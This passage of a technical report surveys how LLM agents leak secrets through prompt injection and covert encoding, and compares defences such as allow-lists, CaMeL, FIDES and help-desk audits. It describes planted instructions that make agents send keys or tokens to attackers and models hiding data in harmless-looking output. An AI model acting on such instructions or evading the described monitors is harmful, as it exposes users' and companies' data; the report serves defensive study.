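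Anthropic later improved the judge with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the share of Apollo's attacks that the judge missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks included data theft and other harmful actions. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against the same generation of models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to prevent.

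Anthropic also compared the judge with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, and the judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the judge is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11 percent and wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any judge could recognise a command that looks like a normal set-up step but runs a stranger's malicious program.

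### False alarms on ordinary identifiers

Business software contains many harmless strings that look like secrets. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of the ticket number "TIC-987-65-4321", which contains the pattern of a US social security number. A filter that blocked everything that matched this pattern would stop the lamp shop's assistant from referring to some of its own tickets.

Programmers have long had this problem with scanners that search source code for passwords and keys. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) traced many false alarms to broad rules, such as one that treated any string ending in "key" or "token" as a credential. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on web applications, and one tool produced 1,402 false alarms. Another reported every value shaped like a UUID, a long identifier that software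 assigns to records and page elements, and only 41.1 percent of its findings were real credentials.

Entropy rules have the same weakness. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran one scanner on 292,527 lines of code from four projects. The scanner reported ten secrets, all of them false alarms. Its entropy rule had flagged a list of the characters allowed in web addresses, which scores very high because no character repeats. Ten alarms is not many for that much code, but someone who checks them all and finds no secrets might ignore later alarms.

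Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms when real leaks are rare. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant writes 10,000 ticket descriptions a month and ten of them contain a leak. A judge that finds 93 percent of leaks and flags 5 percent of harmless text would catch about nine leaks and raise about 500 false alarms. A judge that flags only 0.4 percent of harmless text would raise about 40, which one employee could review.

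A model can help separate real secrets from false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on strings that a pattern-based tool had flagged. It then tested the model on 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 lookalikes, so flagging every string would have been wrong half the time. The model's F1 score was 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

Tests with canaries make filters look better than they would be in practice. Rahman and Kim note that a random canary never appears in harmless text, so a filter that searches for it will rarely raise a false alarm. A customer's address, however, belongs in a delivery note but may be confidential in a ticket that someone else can read, so a filter that recognises the address must also check whether the reader may see it.

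### Leaks that don't contain the secret

A model's output can reveal a secret without containing it in any form. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B had one of five secrets in its context and produced a list of random numbers. A single list was enough to identify the secret in 77.2 percent of 250 trials, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Only about 2 percent of the lists contained an exact copy of the secret, and accuracy stayed above 73 percent when the researchers filtered out near-copies.

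Choosing between five known candidates is much easier than discovering an unknown password. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly, each list carried about 1.1 bits of information about the secret, while a four-digit PIN has 13.3. The effect also disappeared when the model could use only the numbers from 1 to 10, because its lists were then nearly identical whatever the secret was. But a filter that searches for the secret would find nothing to block in most of the revealing lists. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) similarly criticises existing filters for checking for known secrets but not for data hidden in harmless-looking text.

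Some researchers therefore look for signs of a leak in the model instead of its output. *PromptKeeper* (2024) uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and lets the developer choose how to balance missed leaks against false alarms. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues trained a probe to detect from a model's internal activity when it was secretly encoding data. After training on eight families of encoding, the probe detected a ninth with an AUC of 0.975 to 1. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing would give 0.5.

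*The Model's Tell* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for LeakGauge, another detector based on the model's own signals, including on attacks absent from its training data. A high AUC can still mean many false alarms. In the same tests, a simpler method with an AUC of about 0.88 flagged more than a quarter of harmless cases on one model. Companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, so they would need the provider to run a probe like the one in *MIRAGE*.

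## Which designs close the channels, and at what cost?

A filter has to recognise a secret in whatever form the model writes it. Other defences avoid that problem by removing one of the four conditions for a leak: a secret in the context, an attacker's influence over the model, a write whose content the model can vary, or a way to read what was written. Each of these defences also removes something the application could do before.

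### Warnings, delimiters and training

The easiest defences to implement only make the model less likely to comply and remove none of the four conditions. For example, Praetorian recommends that applications like Ho's target enclose the user's input in delimiters, markers that separate it from the developer's instructions.

Lan and colleagues tried delimiters and a hardened system prompt on their web-summarising agent. The hardened prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never follow instructions in it. They ran each defence 30 times against a planted instruction that asked for the whole key.

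| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Delimiters around the page, with a warning | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% |
| Both | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of web domains | 0% |

The hardened prompt alone and the hardened prompt with delimiters differed by only three runs, so the delimiters may have added nothing there either. The agent ran on a small model, and a stronger one might follow the warnings more reliably. But delimiters are even less suited to stopping Ho's attack, because the text inside them would have been a request to add a user, and the assistant's job was to act on such requests.

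Rahman and Kim reduced leaks by rewording the rule that protected the session token. Under the original rule, GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9 percent of reworded attacks. It didn't leak the token in any of 120 trials when the rule listed forbidden actions, such as signing, encoding and logging the token, and also banned transmitting it "in any form". When they kept the list but dropped that phrase, GPT-4o leaked the token in 48.8 percent of 80 trials. Such a phrase is worth including because it is easy to add, but a developer can't know whether it will work on the next model or the next attack.

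They also tested SecAlign, a published defence that trains a model to follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore those in another. On an agent using Llama 3.1 8B, reworded attacks leaked the token in 21.2 percent of trials when the input had no separate parts, 38.8 percent when the web page had its own part, and 32.5 percent when the model also had SecAlign's training. SecAlign stopped a standard attack, an order to print a set phrase, in all 20 trials, while the untrained model obeyed the order every time. The training therefore worked on the kind of attack it was designed for but didn't carry over to an agent with tools.

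Rahman and Kim caution against ranking the three results, because identical runs can differ by several percentage points. The figures are weak evidence that separation made the leak worse, but good evidence that neither separation nor SecAlign came close to stopping it.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

Praetorian advises developers to treat system prompts as secrets and to avoid putting sensitive information or logic in them. The second measure is more useful because it keeps sensitive content out of the model's context.

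In the lamp shop, the assistant doesn't need the password for the payment service, because the shop's software can add it when carrying out the model's tool call. The payment software can enforce the refund limit whatever the model writes. The shop's software can also check who is logged in and load only that customer's orders, so that no request can extract anyone else's.

This defence works against direct attacks, indirect attacks and accidental leaks. But the assistant needs some information to do its job, such as the complaint it is summarising or the instructions it has to follow. The developer has to protect that information by controlling where the model can write it.

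### Limiting what a field may hold

Praetorian's first recommendation is to validate every field the model fills in. An email field should accept only email addresses, and a search field should reject Base64. A valid email address can still carry about 310 bits of data.

A stricter check accepts a value only if it appears, character for character, in the user's message. The model then can't write any part of the system prompt that the user hasn't already typed. A check against the whole context would also accept text from the system prompt.

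A little capacity remains, since the model can choose which part of the message to copy, and an attacker might get it to base that choice on the secret. A message of *n* characters contains at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 different stretches of text. For 200 characters that is 20,100, so each choice can carry at most 14.3 bits, while 100 characters of free text can carry 800 bits. Extracting a 4,000-character prompt would therefore take more than 2,200 requests instead of 40. Doubling the length of the message would add only about two bits per request.

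The application can remove most of the model's remaining choice by having ordinary software find the complete email addresses in the message. If there is exactly one, the software copies it into the form, and the model decides only whether to open the form.

The strict check makes the assistant less convenient, because a user who writes "same address as last time" or "john at example dot com" has to type the address again. It also works only for values that a user would state exactly, such as names and order numbers. It doesn't suit a ticket description, which is useful because the model puts the problem in its own words. For a device search, the application could let the model choose from a list of devices the user may see. With 1,000 devices, that choice would carry about 10 bits.

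Praetorian also suggests using a second model to check inputs and outputs, and monitoring for high-entropy strings and repeated similar requests. The second model is a content filter and misses some leaks. An alert about a long series of requests arrives after the first pieces of data have leaked, and one piece can contain a whole password.

### Limiting who can read the write

In Lan and colleagues' test, an allow-list let the agent contact only four domains. The agent tried to send the key in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every request without examining its contents. An allow-list also reduced the leak rate to zero in Rahman and Kim's tests, whatever encoding the attacker asked for. They point out that this result was guaranteed, because they counted a request as a leak only if it went to an untrusted host.

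Lan and colleagues' attacker used a domain that was clearly not on the list of permitted sites. They warn that a real attacker could break into a permitted site or use an open redirect, a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address. The list also blocks legitimate requests to unfamiliar sites, which makes it impractical for an agent that researches the web.

An allow-list doesn't stop a leak when the attacker can read what the model writes to a permitted destination. In the Supabase scenario, the model wrote the tokens to the company's own database, and in the attack on Superhuman, it used a Google address that the program allowed. If the lamp shop allowed its assistant to contact only the shop's ticket system, the assistant could still copy a private staff note into a message to the customer.

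To prevent that, the rule has to account for who can read each record as well as which server holds it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker's report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. GitHub is a permitted destination, since the agent has to post comments there, but the comments are public. In Microsoft's design, the file has a "private" label and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment.

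Software can also look up who will be able to read data just before writing it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype for Teams, its workplace chat program. Before an agent posts a message, the software checks whether everyone in the channel is allowed to read the text. If they are, the message goes out. If not, and the agent has read untrusted text, the software first asks the user, naming the people who would gain access.

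This check is only as reliable as the permission records it uses. A file that anyone with the link can open has no list of readers, so the developer should treat it as public.

### Narrower access and confirmation

Microsoft's rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. The simplest response is to let the agent do less. A read-only database connection would have kept Cursor from writing tokens into a ticket, and an access token limited to one GitHub project would have kept an agent from reading the others. With these limits, the user has to grant more access before the agent can make a change or work across several projects.

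Read-only access doesn't stop leaks through web searches and page requests. Microsoft proposes restricting tools according to the annotations that developers can attach to them in MCP. An agent could always use a tool marked as read-only and limited to a known system, but it could pass only public data to a read-only tool that reaches outside. The rule depends on accurate annotations, which may be false if the tool's developer is malicious.

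Requiring confirmation still lets the model write, but a person must approve the write before it reaches a reader. This can help only against indirect attacks, and only if the user notices something wrong. Lan and colleagues argue that users usually can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is legitimate.

People also stop paying attention when software asks for approval too often. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this can happen to even the most cautious users, and mentions a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

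Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by asking users to approve data instead of actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks. Once the agent has read the email, a strict system would ask the user to approve each task. Alternatively, the user can read the email once and endorse it, which means marking it as trusted, and the agent can then do all ten. This lets the user review one request carefully instead of rushing through ten, but if they overlook an instruction planted in the email, they approve that too.

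Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrets because whether someone may share private information depends on who will receive it. They still ask about each disclosure.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Capability isolation keeps an attacker from influencing the part of the system that holds the secret. Rahman and Kim built a simple version in which the same Llama model played two roles. The planner held the token and chose the tool call but never received the web page. The reader summarised the page but had neither the token nor any tools. An instruction planted in the page could therefore corrupt the summary but couldn't reach the token.

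None of the 80 reworded attacks or the 100 plainly worded ones leaked the token. The paper also mentions one slip by the planner in 100 runs, but doesn't explain how this fits with the absence of leaks. A slip is possible because the planner still has the secret and can make a mistake even without an attack.

The agent kept 90 percent of its usefulness, meaning that its summaries of clean pages named the main subjects in nine of ten runs. This was an easy test, because the plan was always to summarise the page, whatever was on it. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the planner can't make a plan without knowing what the email contains.

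### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

The planner/reader split comes from Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The planner writes a correct plan, which is to look up the address and send the document. But the reader has to extract the address from the notes, and an instruction planted there can make it return the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

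Their system, CaMeL, adds checks on the data that passes between the steps. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
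3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable and tags it with its source and permitted readers. Because the email is untrusted, so is the address.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool. If the recipient is a known, trusted address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

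*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of CaMeL's successors, explains that an instruction that reaches the quarantined model can change only a variable's value, and that the tags exist to control where that value goes.

The rules can make many tasks impossible. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. Without the rules, it completed 66.7 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8 percent with MiMo-v2.5. With the rules, it completed 37.5 percent with either model. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the rules on, but a few succeeded with the rules off.

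Much of CaMeL's protection came from planning before reading. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 required a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit just by separating planning from reading, without writing a rule for every tool.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL leaves it marked as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also doesn't track the loop that retries failed programs. Whether the rules blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

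### How FIDES labels data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies information-flow control to an agent that decides each step as it goes. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every source was, and only people who could read every source may read it.

Microsoft gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to Alex to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, because only Alex may read both emails. The software therefore won't send the answer to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the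 agent could send him the answer without approval. The check works just as well when, as in this example, there is no attacker and the agent would leak the figures by being too helpful.

A simple version of this system quickly becomes unusable, because one untrusted email makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. The software inserts the contents when it runs the call. If the agent needs a summary, a quarantined model reads the variable and stores the summary in a new variable.

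Sometimes the plan depends on an email's contents, as when a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if the email requests a meeting. The planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. Since that answer carries at most one bit, the developer can decide to trust it. The planner can also open the full email, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it may do next.

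Before each tool call, the software can check two rules. An action with consequences must come from trusted data, and everyone who can read the destination must be allowed to read what the agent sends there. Costa and colleagues tested these rules on AgentDojo. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o. With them, none did. The rules reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed:

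| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with the same rules. But it averaged only 50 percent across the four areas, compared with about 84 percent for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o.

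Neither CaMeL nor FIDES is designed for Ho's attack. Both treat the user's request as trusted, and Costa and colleagues assume that the system prompt is public. A developer could label the prompt as secret, but everything the model wrote would also be labeled secret, so the reader rule would block the model from filling in any form field the user can see. If the developer let trusted requests override the rule, Ho's request would override it too, because it would count as trusted. For direct attacks, the practical choice is still to keep secrets out of the context or have ordinary software fill in the fields.

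### What the newer systems cost

Researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to get the same protection while letting agents complete more tasks. RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 with its rules on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced, and labels can't distinguish a false bill from a real one.

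RANDORI's planner can endorse some untrusted data in advance, before it reads anything an attacker could have written. When the researchers removed this ability, completion fell from 75 to 62.5 percent on one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent on another. RANDORI also enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, so the two are not fully comparable. RANDORI's proofs do, however, address the kind of tracking error that the researchers found in CaMeL.

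Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated how much protection hinders agents. Those tests compared a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected one that, in a real product, would need approval for every consequential action. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the agent about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9 percent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. The argument is fair for products that ask before each action, but weaker for those that already let agents act alone.

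*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a drop in performance of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when the test simulated a person approving some of the blocked actions.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, report almost no loss of performance. The main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker and gets back only values that fit a fixed structure. On AgentDojo, 0.78 percent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.36 percent of tasks, compared with 63.54 percent without protection. With isolation alone, without the system's additional checks, 2.19 percent of attacks succeeded. These rates are low, but they don't guarantee security. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", since an attacker will look for the attacks that still work.

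Most of these systems require developers to rebuild the agent. ARGUS, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), instead monitors an existing agent from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It compares the user's request with what the agent's processes do, stops an offending process and lets the agent try another way. It stopped between 61.1 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the model, and agents kept at least 96.8 percent of their usefulness. ARGUS suits agents that run commands on a Linux machine, but it might not distinguish a leak into a ticket on an approved server from any other connection.

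Label creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels through a system, remains a problem for information-flow control. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated it without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using groups of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. Fewer calls became sensitive when agents could talk to each other directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But direct links are harder to monitor because connecting every pair of agents takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, so these systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

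One approach is to keep a label only if the labeled data influenced the result. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this influence from the model and removes labels that seem unnecessary. In its AgentDojo test, a rule like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls, but a wrong estimate could remove a label that mattered.

Computer-use agents work from pictures of the screen, so if FIDES hides everything on the screen, the planner can't see what it is doing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version that lets the planner read yes/no answers about the screen. It limits the number of calls because a planner could eventually learn everything by asking enough questions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents.

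Developers can already try FIDES, which Microsoft added to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. They have to label each data source themselves, and the software treats anything without a label as trusted and public. If they forget to label the staff notes, the software will let the agent post them.

### A worked audit of a help desk

Suppose the lamp shop expands its assistant into a help desk. The assistant's context contains the system prompt, the customer's order, product reviews by strangers, and staff notes about the customer. It fills in refund forms, updates tickets, writes logs, saves complaint summaries as files, and sends emails.

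The auditor lists every field the model can write to and finds out who can read each one, including readers the developers may have forgotten, such as the contractor who maintains the log dashboard. The auditor then calculates how much data each field can carry, at 8 bits per character, and chooses a control.

| Channel | Readers before the audit | Control | Most bits per write, before and after |
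|---|---|---|---|
| Order number on the refund form | Customer | Software copies it from the open order page | 160 → 0 |
| Reason on the refund form | Customer | One of eight categories | 800 → 3 |
| Ticket message | Customer | No staff notes or other customers' data in the context; plain text without links or images | 4,000 → 4,000 |
| Log entry for the message | Engineers, contractor | Record its length instead of its text | 4,000 → 9 |
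| Complaint summary file | Anyone with the link | Access only for staff who may read the notes; plain text | 16,000 → 16,000 |
| Email | Any address the model writes | Software sends one of 20 templates to the address on the order | 8,000 → 4.3 |

The log still carries about nine bits because a message can have any length from 0 to 500 characters. The engineers lose the text they might need to trace a fault, so the shop may prefer to keep full logs for a day where the contractor can't see them.

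The file and the ticket message still carry as much information as before. The shop has changed who reads the file, and it has changed the context for the ticket message by using a separate session for the staff notes. Customers can still get the system prompt through a ticket message, so the shop has to remove anything from the prompt that it wouldn't want them to read.

The ticket session may still need a signal that an employee should handle a refund. The session with the notes could send only a yes or no. A dishonest customer may infer even from that answer that the staff suspect something, so the shop has to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

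The auditor then tests a copy of the system in which the email tool records emails instead of sending them. The auditor puts a different random number, called a canary, in each of the system prompt, the staff notes and the order of a second, invented customer. If a canary turns up anywhere else, its value shows which source leaked.

To test indirect attacks, the auditor writes two versions of a product review that are identical except that one contains a planted instruction. A test customer asks the same question about the lamp with each version in place, and the auditor saves every form, message, log entry, file and email. As in Rahman and Kim's tests, an attack counts as successful only if it causes a leak that the clean version doesn't. The shop should also record leaks that occur with the clean version, because an accidental leak exposes the same data.

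A search for the plain number can miss copies that were encoded or split across writes. The auditor knows which encodings the planted instructions asked for, so the search can reverse them and join the pieces. The auditor then logs in as the customer, the contractor and someone who has only the file's link, to check what each can open. A canary from the staff notes is supposed to appear in the complaint file, but the customer shouldn't be able to open that file.

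If twenty trials produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 16 percent, by the method Rahman and Kim used for ChatGPT. A hundred trials without a leak lower that limit to 3.7 percent, but only for the wording tested. Small changes in wording had large effects in their experiments, so ten wordings tried ten times each will probably reveal more than one wording tried a hundred times. Some of the wordings should describe the canary as a routine reference number. To test for direct attacks, a tester plays the customer and tries to get each canary into every field.

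The auditor should also test whether the controls work even when the model doesn't misbehave during the test. *Bounded Agents* does this by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate an attacker with full control of the model. In the lamp shop, the auditor could send the email software a request with a stranger's address. If the software accepts it, the control is broken, even if the model never made such a request in a hundred trials.

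The shop needs to repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt, the tools or the surrounding software changes. For example, if an update made the ticket system fetch a preview of every web address in a message, a ticket could send data to an outside server even though nobody had changed the assistant.
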